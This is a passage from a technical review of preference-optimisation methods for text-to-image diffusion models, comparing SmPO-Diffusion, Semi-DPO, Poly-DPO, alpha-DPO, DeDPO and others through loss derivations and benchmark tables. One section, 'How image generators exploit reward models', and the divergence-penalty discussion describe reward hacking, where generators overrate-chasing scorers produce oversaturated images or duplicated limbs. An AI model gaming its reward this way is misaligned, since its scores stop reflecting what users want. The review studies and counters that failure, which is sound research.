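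The last step may also combine two changes, because SmPO-Diffusion uses PickScore to determine the winners as well as to set the weights. If the earlier rows kept the users' own choices, as Diffusion-DPO does, some of the gain could come from the new winners rather than the weights. Training on PickScore's winners with binary labels would separate the two effects.

Smoothing improves scores about as much as tuning ordinary settings does. Inversion can use classifier-free guidance, which strengthens the influence of the prompt. Changing the guidance value from 1 to 0 lowered PickScore by 0.30, more than smoothing added. Increasing the number of inversion steps from 9 to 19 raised HPSv2.1 by 0.19, although training then took 67 GPU hours.

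### Gamma and the weight on clear pairs

The gamma tests help show which part of the weighting matters. In SmPO-Diffusion, p has an upper limit, so each value of gamma implies a maximum weight. The first row below is the version with inversion and ReNoise but no smoothing, where every pair has a weight of 1.

| Gamma | Largest possible weight | PickScore | HPSv2.1 | ImageReward | Aesthetic | CLIP |
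|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 1 | 21.87 | 29.01 | 0.778 | 5.786 | 36.73 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 21.71 | 28.50 | 0.775 | 5.712 | 36.41 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 21.94 | 28.57 | 0.772 | 5.812 | 36.79 |
| 10 | 4.6 | 22.08 | 29.31 | 0.885 | 5.831 | 37.19 |
| 20 | 9.2 | 21.96 | 29.27 | 0.854 | 5.798 | 36.93 |

With a gamma of 2, every pair gets less weight than it would without smoothing, and contested pairs get the least. This setting is closest to the original idea of learning less from pairs people are unsure about, but all five scores are lower than without smoothing. With a gamma of 10, clear pairs get a weight above 1, and all five scores are higher than without smoothing. The benefit therefore seems to need extra weight on clear pairs, not just less weight on contested ones.

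Some of smoothing's gain could come from a better overall β. Raising gamma is equivalent to raising β, so a gamma of 2 may do badly simply because the overall β is too low. Lu and colleagues tried several values of gamma and β for the smoothed method, but the unsmoothed results come from a single setting.

The equivalence also provides a rough check on the noise in these results. Training with gamma at 5 and β at 2,000 uses the same loss as training with gamma at 10 and β at 1,000. Lu and colleagues ran both, and the scores differed by 0.04 on PickScore, 0.12 on HPSv2.1, 0.06 on ImageReward, 0.01 on the aesthetic predictor and 0.18 on CLIP. Smoothing's gains are larger than these differences, but not by a wide margin, since the differences are between a fifth and just over half of the gains. Their formula for the learning rate gives the second run steps twice as large, which may explain the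 differences.

Raising gamma to 20 lowers all five scores slightly. Lu and colleagues suggest that this value over-optimises the reward model. They reason that gamma controls how strongly the loss responds to PickScore, so a high value makes the generator follow PickScore's largest score gaps, including any that are mistakes.

The results give this explanation little support. If the generator had over-optimised PickScore, its PickScore should have stayed high while the other scores fell, but it fell too, from 22.08 to 21.96. The same paper also attributes the decline at high β to the opposite problem, a penalty that holds the model too close to its starting point. Yet gamma and β are interchangeable, and the scores at a gamma of 20 are close to those at a β of 3,000 or 5,000.

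Updates that fade too early would explain both declines. With a weight of 9.2, a clear pair's loss falls to 0.05 at a margin of 0.3, whereas with a weight of 1 it reaches that level at a margin of 3. The clearest pairs therefore stop contributing when the model has barely changed. This explanation better fits the simultaneous fall in all five scores, although the falls are small enough that a second run might not reproduce them.

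### The same reward model as labeller and judge

PickScore provides the training labels and also scores the results, so a higher PickScore partly shows that training worked as intended. Scores from the other four scorers also rose, and Lu and colleagues tested how much the gains depend on PickScore by using each scorer in turn to compute the preference weights. The next table shows the change from the version without smoothing.

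| Scorer used for the labels | PickScore | HPSv2.1 | ImageReward | Aesthetic | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | +0.21 | +0.30 | +0.11 | +0.05 | +0.46 |
| HPSv2.1 | 0.00 | +0.49 | +0.11 | 0.00 | +0.08 |
| ImageReward | −0.10 | −0.03 | +0.09 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| Aesthetic | +0.14 | +0.25 | +0.05 | +0.17 | −0.57 |
| CLIP | −0.09 | −0.24 | +0.07 | −0.03 | +0.35 |

Every scorer gives the model trained with its labels a higher score than the unsmoothed model. Only PickScore's labels also clearly improve all the other scores. ImageReward's labels slightly lower the four other scores compared with no smoothing, and the aesthetic predictor's labels worsen the match to the prompt. The benefit of smoothing in these tests depends heavily on the source of the probabilities. Lu and colleagues suggest that PickScore does well because it was trained on Pick-a-Pic itself, so its scores act as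 a cleaned-up version of the data set's labels.

However, the swap changes the weights as well as the labels, even with the same gamma, because each scorer spreads its scores differently between its lowest and highest values. ImageReward might have done better with a gamma chosen for it.

Agreement between the five scorers is also weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent, because four of them are based on CLIP. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* that PickScore and HPSv2 are fine-tuned versions of CLIP and that the aesthetic predictor uses CLIP's features. ImageReward is based on a different model, BLIP.

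Lu and colleagues also asked six people to judge SDXL images for 50 prompts. For each prompt, participants chose the best of four images, one from each model:

| Model | Share of overall choices |
|---|---|
| SmPO-Diffusion | 72% |
| Diffusion-DPO | 22% |
| MaPO | 3% |
| SDXL before training | 3% |

The six human judges also chose SmPO-Diffusion's images 63% of the time for visual appeal and 67% of the time for fidelity to the prompt. These results are the only evidence for the method that does not rely on a reward model, and the lead is too large to be explained by the small number of prompts. But six people represent a narrow range of tastes, and they judged the complete method, so their choices do not show how much smoothing contributed.

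Lu and colleagues also did not examine disagreement, which is the reason for using soft labels. With six opinions on the same images, they could have checked whether people disagreed most often where PickScore gives a p near 0.5, but they report only pooled percentages and do not compare PickScore's probabilities with real vote shares.

### How image generators exploit reward models

Researchers who train image generators by reinforcement learning usually call over-optimisation of a reward model "reward hacking". Because these generators keep producing new images during training, they can find ones that a scorer overrates. This is harder in SmPO-Diffusion, which trains on a fixed set of images. The reinforcement learning results are still useful because they involve the same scorers.

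In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the image generator FLUX.1-dev to maximise HPSv2. Three scores not used in training rose: PickScore from 22.42 to 22.62, ImageReward from 1.27 to 1.34 and aesthetic score from 6.13 to 6.20. But the images became oversaturated, and the generator's score on UniGenBench, a detailed test of prompt-following that they built, fell from 61.3 to 58.8. A joint rise in these three scores, like the one in the SmPO-Diffusion tests, therefore does not rule out over-optimisation.

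Wang and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation. It generates several images per prompt, subtracts their average score from each score and divides by the standard deviation. Two images scoring 0.30 and 0.31 end up at −1 and +1, as do two scoring 0.20 and 0.40, so a negligible difference influences training as much as a large one.

SmPO-Diffusion avoids this amplification. If those were scaled scores, it would give the narrow gap a preference weight of 0.05 and the wide gap a weight of 1. This is a good reason to use the size of the gap when small differences in score are mostly noise.

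*Pref-GRPO* instead discards the size of the gap. A second model compares every pair of images in the group, and each image's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. This raised the UniGenBench score to 69.5, compared with 63.6 for the best model trained on ordinary scores. The comparison model was also a different, reasoning-based judge, so the experiment does not show whether the gain came from using win rates or from the better judge.

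Hong and colleagues found some of the same failures in Janus-Pro, which generates an image token by token instead of by removing noise. Training on HPS raised both HPS and the aesthetic score, but the images became less faithful to the prompt. PickScore did not rise consistently. Other rewards had different effects. An object detector, for example, encouraged simple scenes with the required objects in the middle. Every reward they tested allowed structural errors, such as bent tennis rackets and duplicated limbs.

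They then built 202 pairs, each with one sound image and one with such errors. HPS scored the sound image higher in 53% of pairs and the aesthetic predictor in 42%. ImageReward did so in 68%, counting ties as half. Two of the scorers in the SmPO-Diffusion tests were therefore close to guessing or worse, and would do little to reveal this kind of damage if training introduced it.

Over-optimisation does not always cancel the benefit of training. The HPS-trained Janus-Pro still beat its starting model on WISE, a separate benchmark, with realism rising from 0.36 to 0.45. Hong and colleagues raised the realism score to 0.58 by adding a reward for images without structural errors. That reward comes from a vision-language model whose instructions they tuned on about 200 examples.

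### Whether a penalty for leaving the reference model helps

DPO and most of these reinforcement learning methods use the same defence, a penalty on divergence from the reference model. Researchers disagree about how well it works on images. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, argue that the penalty limits reward hacking and preserves diversity, but slows learning and reduces exploration. Their method applies it only to the roughly 10% of images whose rewards seem least reliable.

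They find those images by comparing each one's rank under the training reward with its rank under two other scorers. An image that beats 95% of its batch on the training reward but an average of only 40% on the other two gets a suspicion score of 0.55. They also periodically replace the reference model with a recent copy of the model being trained. They report that this selective penalty was enough to prevent reward hacking without slowing the rise in reward. The method relies on the scorers making different errors, and the HPSv2 experiment shows that they don't always do so.

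Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) are more sceptical of the penalty. In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, they found that it mainly slows training. When runs with and without it reached similar rewards, the images showed similar faults, such as repeated styles or missing backgrounds. Training on several rewards at once delayed these faults but did not prevent them, so they still recommend stopping training early.

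The two accounts are easier to reconcile when we consider what each comparison holds constant. After the same number of training steps, a penalised model has usually changed less and seems less degraded. Comparing models at the same reward is a stricter test of whether the penalty guides training towards better images. Liang and colleagues made that comparison by inspecting images, but did not measure the faults.

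In *Explore or Converge?*, Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison. They trained SD1.5 with several methods until the aesthetic score was close to 6.0, then measured how varied the images were using LPIPS and the Inception Score. LPIPS estimates how different images look to people, and the Inception Score is higher when images are both recognisable and varied.

| Method | Aesthetic | PickScore | LPIPS | Inception Score |
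|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD1.5 before training | 5.51 | 21.29 | 0.646 | 30.3 |
| DDPO | 6.00 | 20.99 | 0.601 | 26.2 |
| DPOK | 5.96 | 21.12 | 0.643 | 28.2 |
| D3PO | 5.97 | 21.10 | 0.640 | 28.0 |
| SGPO | 5.97 | 21.56 | 0.653 | 29.8 |

DDPO and DPOK are both reinforcement learning methods, but DDPO normally lacks the divergence penalty that DPOK uses. At nearly the same aesthetic score, DPOK kept almost all of the original LPIPS diversity, and its Inception Score fell about half as much as DDPO's. This suggests the penalty does more than slow training, although the two methods differ in other ways and DPOK scored lower on ImageReward. D3PO, which adapts DPO to individual denoising steps, did about as well as DPOK.

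Yan and colleagues blame reward hacking partly on giving every denoising step the same final reward. Their method, SGPO, applies the preference reward only in the middle steps, where the image takes shape, and in the last steps it pulls the result towards the starting model's output.

### SEE-DPO and the loss of variety

A divergence penalty can only preserve the variety that the reference model already has. Shekhar, Singh and Zhang (2025), in *SEE-DPO*, argue that this is often too little in image generators, and that preference training then reduces it further. They add a reward for entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability. Writing λ for the strength of this term, the new objective is:

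maximise: average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref) + βλ × entropy of π

The solution has the same form as in DPO, but with a flatter reference model and a larger effective β:

π_best ∝ π_ref^(1/(1 + λ)) × exp( reward / (β(1 + λ)) )

Suppose the reference model produces one kind of image 90% of the time and another 10%, and the two have equal rewards. Ordinary DPO would keep those proportions. With λ = 3, the value used for Diffusion-DPO, they become 63% and 37%. In the diffusion loss, the change gives the reference model's denoising errors less weight than the trained model's.

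Shekhar and colleagues added the entropy term to three DPO methods on SD1.5. Diffusion-DPO used people's choices from a fixed set of images. D3PO and SPO, a method that scores partly denoised images, generated new images during training and ranked them with versions of PickScore. With the entropy term, Diffusion-DPO improved on all six quality scores, with PickScore rising from 20.79 to 21.01. The other two methods improved on every score except the aesthetic one. The researchers tuned β and λ for their own versions but ran the originals with default settings, so the comparison somewhat favours the entropy term.

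They measured variety by generating several images per prompt. A larger pixel difference or a lower structural similarity means more variety.

| Method | Pixel difference | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|
| SD1.5 before training | 0.375 | 0.210 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 0.374 | 0.241 |
| Diffusion-DPO with entropy | 0.430 | 0.206 |
| D3PO | 0.246 | 0.419 |
| D3PO with entropy | 0.305 | 0.318 |
| SPO | 0.445 | 0.167 |
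| SPO with entropy | 0.438 | 0.158 |

D3PO lost about a third of the original pixel difference, and the entropy term restored less than half of what was lost. Diffusion-DPO lost very little. Noise can also raise these measures, which may be why SPO appears more varied than the starting model. In a study, ten participants rated the entropy versions at least 6% better for diversity, with little change in how well the images matched the prompt.

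Unlike an entropy reward, preference weights do not favour a wider range of images. If PickScore consistently scores one style much higher than others, SmPO-Diffusion pushes the model towards that style harder than binary labels would. Lu and colleagues did not measure diversity, but they noticed that their model could produce overly feminised figures for prompts that do not mention gender. They attribute this to stereotypes in Pick-a-Pic.

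Longer training is the other untested risk. In the SEE-DPO experiments without the entropy term, D3PO's reward kept rising while its images became noisy and repetitive, and SPO's scores stalled at a low level. Diffusion-DPO showed no such early failure. Shekhar and colleagues attribute this to its much larger data set, but it also had no opportunity to generate images that PickScore would overrate.

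SmPO-Diffusion has the same protection, since PickScore rates only existing images, and its published runs were short. Its loss always favours a larger margin, but nobody has reported what happens if training continues. Lu and colleagues suggest moving to online training next, but the method would lose the protection of a fixed data set if PickScore then rated the model's own new images.

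## Disagreement between people or conflict between qualities

Suppose ten people compare two images generated from the prompt "a fox wearing a green scarf". Image A is a beautiful picture of a fox, but the scarf is missing. Image B includes the scarf but looks flat. Five people prefer each image.

When ten people split evenly between images A and B, a preference probability of 0.5 treats the split as disagreement between people. Several recent papers on image generators suggest that such a split can instead arise because one label has to cover several qualities and each image is better on some of them. If the same ten people had been asked separately about beauty and fit to the prompt, nearly all of them might have agreed that A is prettier and that B fits the prompt better.

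The explanations overlap, because people can agree about each quality and still weigh them differently. Suppose A leads by 2 on looks and B leads by 2 on fidelity to the prompt. Someone who gives looks three quarters of the weight sees a net gap of 1 in A's favour and picks A 73% of the time under the Bradley-Terry model. Someone with the opposite weights picks A 27% of the time. A crowd split evenly between these two types has a p of 0.5, and so does a crowd in which everyone weighs the two qualities equally. The Pick-a-Pic users' choices were easier to predict with personal weights, which suggests that people do weigh qualities differently.

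With an accurate p of 0.5, Geometric DPO would learn nothing from the fox pair. This avoids teaching the model something false, but it also discards two judgments that almost everybody shares. SmPO-Diffusion might still train on the pair, since PickScore tends to score attractive images higher and could rate A well above B.

### The argument from conflicting gradients

The fullest case for the second explanation comes from Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Noisy Preferences*, who propose a method called Semi-DPO. They take one quality at a time, such as fidelity to the prompt, and divide the pairs into those where the winner is better on that quality and those where it is worse. A training step on an aligned pair improves the quality, and a step on a conflicting pair harms it. They prove that the variance of this effect across pairs is at least:

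share aligned × share conflicting × (average improvement + average harm)²

If 70% of pairs are aligned and every step has an effect of size 1, the bound is 0.84. Liu and colleagues conclude that the updates keep undoing each other, which slows training and makes it unstable.

The proof establishes that the effect varies, but not that the variation does damage. In this example the average effect is still an improvement of 0.4. Over a batch of 2,000 pairs, a variance of 0.84 gives the average a standard error of only 0.02, so the conflicting pairs slow progress on fidelity without reversing it. Some of the harm to fidelity may also reflect what people want. A user who picks the fox without a scarf has accepted worse fidelity for a better picture, and a model trained to please that user should sometimes do the same.

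Smoothing can shrink the bound if the reward model gives conflicting pairs similar scores, because a low preference weight makes the harmful steps smaller. But smoothing can't change the direction of those steps, and it also shrinks their useful part.

### Semi-DPO: filter first, then relabel

Semi-DPO first selects pairs without a conflict. Liu and colleagues scored the Pick-a-Pic images with PickScore, HPSv2, ImageReward, CLIP and the LAION aesthetic predictor. They counted a pair as clean only if all five models gave the higher score to the image that the user chose. Leaving out ties, 176,999 pairs passed, or about 21%. The fox pair would probably fail whichever image the user chose, since the aesthetic predictor should score A higher and CLIP should score B higher.

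That low share is weaker evidence of conflict than it looks. If five scorers all measured the same overall quality, each agreed with the user on 70% of pairs, and their mistakes were independent, all five would agree with the user on only 17% of pairs. Real scorers make overlapping mistakes, which raises the figure, but many of the rejected pairs are probably still near-ties or scoring errors.

The image generator first trains on the clean pairs with the ordinary Diffusion-DPO loss. The sign of its margin on a rejected pair then predicts the winner, and the size gives the confidence. Diffusion-DPO computes the margin at one noise level at a time, so the predicted winner can differ between levels. Semi-DPO replaces the user's choice with these predictions, skipping any whose margin is below a threshold for that range of noise levels. Liu and colleagues then train on the new labels and the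 clean pairs together, and repeat the cycle.

Ideally, the fox pair would have B as the winner at heavy noise, where the model determines whether there is a scarf, and A as the winner at light noise, where it refines the fur. The model could then learn from the strengths of each image. But the qualities may not separate by noise level. Much of A's appeal could come from its lighting and colours, which the model probably determines early, along with the scarf. If a prompt asks for small lettering on a sign, fidelity to the prompt depends on fine detail, which the model refines at light noise. The clean pairs don't help the model choose between qualities, since by construction their winners are better on all five scores.

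The next table gives the average scores of SD1.5 on the HPDv2 prompts. MPS, the Multi-dimensional Preference Score, is a reward model that the filter did not use.

| Training | ImageReward | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | CLIP | MPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.139 | 24.6 | 20.86 | 29.3 | 12.21 |
| Diffusion-DPO, all pairs | 0.339 | 25.9 | 21.31 | 29.7 | 12.74 |
| Clean pairs only | 0.569 | 26.9 | 21.49 | 30.0 | 13.04 |
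| One round of new labels | 0.798 | 28.4 | 21.89 | 30.0 | 13.50 |
| Two rounds of new labels | 0.816 | 28.7 | 21.95 | 29.9 | 13.51 |

Training on a fifth of the pairs gave better scores than the released Diffusion-DPO model, which was trained on all of them. Filtering with only CLIP and the aesthetic predictor produced 82% of the MPS gain from the clean pairs. These two scorers come closest to measuring the qualities that conflict in the fox pair, so the result fits the theory well.

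The new labels then improved every score except CLIP. These gains support the criticism in *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself* (2025) that training only on non-conflicting pairs uses data inefficiently. But CLIP is the score closest to fidelity, which relabelling should also have improved if it was recovering lessons like the scarf. The main ablations in *Learning from Noisy Preferences* vary the number of rounds and scorers but do not compare a label for each noise level with a single new label per pair, so the gain could come from ordinary self-training.

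On SDXL, Semi-DPO had higher HPSv2.1 and aesthetic scores than Diffusion-DPO for all three sets of prompts, but lower CLIP scores for all three. It also scored lower than Diffusion-DPO in five of the eight categories of T2I-CompBench++, which tests whether images combine objects and attributes as described in the prompt.

### Poly-DPO and confident predictions

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ViPO*, start from the same diagnosis but keep every label and change the loss. Two of them also worked on Semi-DPO. Their method, Poly-DPO, comes from writing the DPO loss as a series:

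−log σ(h) = (1 − σ(h)) + (1 − σ(h))²/2 + (1 − σ(h))³/3 + …

Poly-DPO changes the weight of the first term, which amounts to adding one term to the loss:

L(h) = −log σ(h) + α(1 − σ(h))

The developer chooses one value of α for the whole data set. The gradient factor becomes (1 − σ(h)) × (1 + ασ(h)). Li, Wu and colleagues found that α = 8 worked best on Pick-a-Pic. The last column shows the effect of a negative α.

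| Margin h | DPO (α = 0) | α = 8 | α = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.98 | 1.12 | 0.96 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 1.72 | 0.78 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 2.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.96 | 0.014 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.16 | 0.0003 |

Under DPO, a pair that the model ranks firmly against its label (h = −4) has about twice the influence of a pair on which the model is neutral. With α = 8 it has less than half as much, which is sensible if such labels are often mistakes. The same α makes the factor for a confident correct prediction almost nine times DPO's, so the margin keeps growing for longer. By Li, Wu and colleagues' own formula, a positive α reduces the weight of pairs that the model gets wrong but increases the weight of confident correct pairs relative to neutral ones. They nevertheless describe it as reducing the weight of both extremes.

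Poly-DPO therefore exaggerates majorities, whereas probability matching would reproduce them. Suppose many similar pairs share one margin, and 55% of the labels favour the prettier image. The DPO loss is lowest at an implied preference probability of 0.55. The Poly-DPO loss with α = 8 is lowest at 0.71, or at 0.92 if the majority is 70%. For an even split, the minimum stays at 0.5, so if people are evenly divided on pairs like the foxes, Poly-DPO's updates cancel out, as DPO's would. If training has already shifted the model towards scarves, a user's choice of the fox without one changes the model relatively little.

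Both papers tested the same released baselines and report nearly identical figures for them, so their results are unusually easy to compare. The first four columns show results for SD1.5 on the HPDv2 prompts. GenEval checks whether an image matches the objects, numbers, colours and positions in the prompt.

| Method | PickScore | HPSv2.1 | ImageReward | Aesthetic | GenEval, SD1.5 | GenEval, SDXL |
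|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.86 | 24.6 | 0.14 | 5.58 | 42.3 | 55.6 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 21.31 | 25.9 | 0.34 | 5.71 | 43.0 | 58.0 |
| Semi-DPO | 21.95 | 28.7 | 0.82 | 5.90 | 47.3 | 58.4 |
| Poly-DPO | 21.87 | 28.5 | 0.72 | 5.83 | 49.9 | 60.3 |

Semi-DPO has the higher preference scores, though all four scorers also helped select its training pairs. Poly-DPO does better on GenEval, and its gain over Diffusion-DPO is particularly large in counting on SD1.5, from 38.75 to 51.25. Poly-DPO does not separate qualities or check whether a pair contains a conflict, so a method can evidently improve fidelity a good deal without resolving the conflict that Liu and colleagues describe.

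### Whether cleaner data make smoothing unnecessary

Li, Wu and colleagues also built a new data set, ViPO-Image-1M, from the output of recent generators. It has 200,000 pairs in each of five categories: aesthetics, fidelity to the prompt, text in images, human figures and composition. Vision-language models, which take images and text as input, filtered and labelled the pairs. Separate categories remove much of the ambiguity in the fox example, because A can win on aesthetics and B on fidelity.

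On this data, with an SD1.5 model that had already had supervised fine-tuning, Poly-DPO worked best with α close to 0, the value at which it becomes ordinary DPO. Nearby values did about as well. The researchers also made a deliberately easy data set by shuffling the losing images so that they no longer belonged with their winners, and there a negative α worked best. Training does not adjust α, so the researchers found these values by trying several.

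They conclude that sophisticated optimisation becomes unnecessary once the data are good enough. The experiment supports this for Poly-DPO's extra term. The case against preference probabilities is much weaker, because the experiment did not include training on them. "Clean" here also means consistent, and a single AI labeller can give consistent labels on questions that divide people.

The human check on the data suggests that people still disagree even when the question is well defined. Eighteen annotators made 4,378 judgments on a sample of image and video pairs, following instructions specific to each category. The average annotator matched the majority 74.7% of the time by one measure in the paper and 87.2% by another. A binary label overstates agreement on pairs where the annotators disagreed, although reflecting the minority's view does not improve a model's score on a test that rates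 images with HPSv2.1.

Better data could make smoothing less useful for raising average scores, since fewer labels would be arbitrary. But someone who trains one model on all five categories would still have to decide, as in the fox pair, how much a missing scarf matters compared with a beautiful picture. Currently, the number of pairs in each category partly determines this.

### Blaming the divergence

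In *α-DPO*, Li, Yang and colleagues attribute the problem to the divergence that the loss minimises. They show that existing DPO objectives amount to minimising the forward KL divergence from a target distribution that combines the reference model with the preferences in the data. This divergence is separate from the penalty that keeps the model near the reference.

The forward divergence averages over the target's outputs, so it becomes very large if the model almost never produces something the target does. The reverse divergence averages over the model's own outputs and penalises such omissions much less. Suppose the target produces one style 90% of the time and another 10%. A model that never produces the second style has an infinite forward divergence but a reverse divergence of only 0.11. If the second style comes only from mislabelled pairs, minimising the forward divergence forces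 the model to reproduce the labelling mistake.

*Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (2025) separately derives the same premise, that Diffusion-DPO approximately minimises the forward divergence when each prompt has many images sampled from the reference model. Pick-a-Pic has pairs of images from several generators, so the equivalence is an idealisation for that dataset.

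The remedy replaces the forward divergence with an α-divergence, a family that includes the forward and reverse divergences as limiting cases. (This α is unrelated to the coefficient in Poly-DPO.) The new loss limits the influence of outliers and concentrates on the most common preferences. The method also adjusts α during training. According to Papernotes' *α-DPO*, a summary of the paper, it adjusts α for each pair, using the model's implied preference probability to measure how trustworthy the label is.

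The summary also gives HPSv2 scores for SDXL. With 20% of the labels reversed, α-DPO scored 30.38, compared with 29.12 for DPO, 28.83 for conservative DPO and 28.77 for robust DPO. With the original labels, the scores were 30.86, 29.77, 30.12 and 30.38, in the same order. α-DPO's lead over DPO was almost as large without the added errors, so either Pick-a-Pic is already very noisy or the method helps for some other reason. With reversed labels, α-DPO and DPO had nearly identical CLIP scores, 0.3312 and 0.3310.

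Li, Yang and colleagues treat mislabelled pairs and pairs that reflect one person's taste in the same way. Neglecting part of the target helps with mislabelled pairs, but for the fox pair, where half of the people want each image, it would be better to cover both. α-DPO would instead learn less from users who disagree with the model's current ranking. If early training happens to favour pretty pictures, α-DPO would start to treat the choices of people who wanted the scarf as noise.

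### Correcting an AI judge with a few human labels

A reward model or AI judge can supply labels cheaply, but its systematic mistakes carry over into those labels. *DeDPO* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) corrects for these mistakes with a small set of human labels. Its loss uses AI labels for all pairs. For pairs that also have a human label, it then adds the loss under the human label and subtracts the loss under the AI label. If the human-labelled pairs are a random sample, this cancels the error from the AI labels on average.

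The same loss can be written as a change of target for the human-labelled pairs. Let s be the AI's label and z the person's, each 1 for image A and 0 for image B. If a quarter of the pairs have human labels, the target for those pairs is:

s + 4(z − s)

Suppose there are many pairs like the foxes, and the AI judge always picks the prettier image, A, while people split evenly. In the quarter of pairs that people label, a vote for A leaves the target at 1 and a vote for B moves it to −3, so the average is −1. The other three quarters keep a target of 1, which brings the overall average to 0.5, the same as the human split. Mixing the two sets of labels without this adjustment would have given 0.875.

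The correction works across many similar pairs but not on any single pair. No model can output a probability of −3, so training on a pair with that target lowers its margin without limit. Robust DPO has the same weakness.

Pham and colleagues tested the method on 5,000 filtered human preferences. They hid three quarters of the labels and replaced them with choices by the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL. The table shows PickScore results.

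| Labels and loss | SD1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| 1,250 human labels, DPO | 21.76 | 22.57 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 AI labels, DPO | 21.71 | 22.61 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 AI labels, DeDPO | 21.91 | 22.83 |
| 5,000 human labels, DPO | 21.88 | 22.84 |

DeDPO performed as well as training on four times as many human labels. On a second data set, HPDv2, the differences were much smaller, and DPO with the mixed labels scored slightly higher than DeDPO on SD1.5.

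Qwen agreed with people on about 80% of pairs, but CLIP agreed on only about 50%, which is no better than guessing. With CLIP as the labeller, the correction should recover little beyond what the 1,250 human labels contain. This was the case on SDXL, where the score was 22.57. On SD1.5, however, DeDPO with CLIP's labels scored 21.90, slightly above DPO with all 5,000 human labels. Better labels can't easily explain that result, and the larger targets may themselves improve training.

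DeDPO treats human choices as correct, so it does not address conflicts between qualities within those choices. It could, however, be added to smoothing. For example, SmPO-Diffusion takes every label from PickScore, and DeDPO's method could in principle use a modest number of human votes to correct a bias towards attractive images in those labels.

### Replacing the comparison with photographs

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026) criticise the images more than the labels in *When Preference Labels Fall Short*. Both images in a typical pair come from a generator, and the winner may still have distorted details or unnatural colours. The label records only that the other image was worse. A preference probability has the same limitation, since a pair of excellent images and a pair of bad ones can both have a probability of 0.5.

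Their alternative needs no human comparisons. They take professional photographs, keep the more colourful ones, and use a detection model to find the most important region of each. An older inpainting model then redraws that region, usually badly. They label the photograph the winner and the damaged copy the loser. The two share a layout and differ mainly in the redrawn region, so the pair isolates a specific fault. They discard pairs in which the damage is barely visible.

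Photographs look different from the generator's own output, so training has two stages. The first teaches the model to rank the photographs above its own images, which moves it towards the photographs. The second applies the ordinary Diffusion-DPO loss to the pairs. Chen and colleagues used 512 constructed pairs, while Pick-a-Pic has more than 1,600 times as many. They report performance comparable to existing preference methods on SD1.5 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, and further gains when they applied the training to models that had already been preference-tuned.

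This approach would discard the fox pair and might instead pair a photograph of a real fox in a scarf with a damaged copy of it. Nearly everyone would prefer the original, so p would be close to 1 and smoothing would have almost no effect. The method avoids contested comparisons by using only pairs that are easy to judge. It still reflects the researchers' taste, because they chose professional photographs and filtered them for colour, and it offers no guidance on how to trade beauty against fidelity when a model cannot achieve both.

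### No direct test against SmPO-Diffusion

Lu and colleagues published SmPO-Diffusion in June 2025, but the main comparisons for Semi-DPO, Poly-DPO and DeDPO do not include it, nor does Papernotes' list of rivals for α-DPO. The closest comparison is between Semi-DPO and InPO, an earlier method from Lu and colleagues that uses inversion with binary labels. Semi-DPO scored 47.3 on GenEval against InPO's 46.7 for SD1.5, and 58.4 against 55.1 for SDXL.

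Comparing scores across the papers would be misleading. On the HPDv2 prompts, untrained SD1.5 scores −0.08 on ImageReward in the SmPO-Diffusion tests and 0.14 in the Semi-DPO tests, partly because one paper reports medians and the other averages. That difference is twice the gain from smoothing itself in SmPO-Diffusion.

A fair test would hold the noisy images, winners and amount of training fixed, and change only how contested pairs are treated. It would also need several people to vote on each pair, with separate questions about appearance and fidelity. With those votes, researchers could distinguish pairs where one image wins on appearance and the other on fidelity from pairs where people disagree about which image is prettier. They could then check whether relabelling, reweighting or smoothing works best on each kind.
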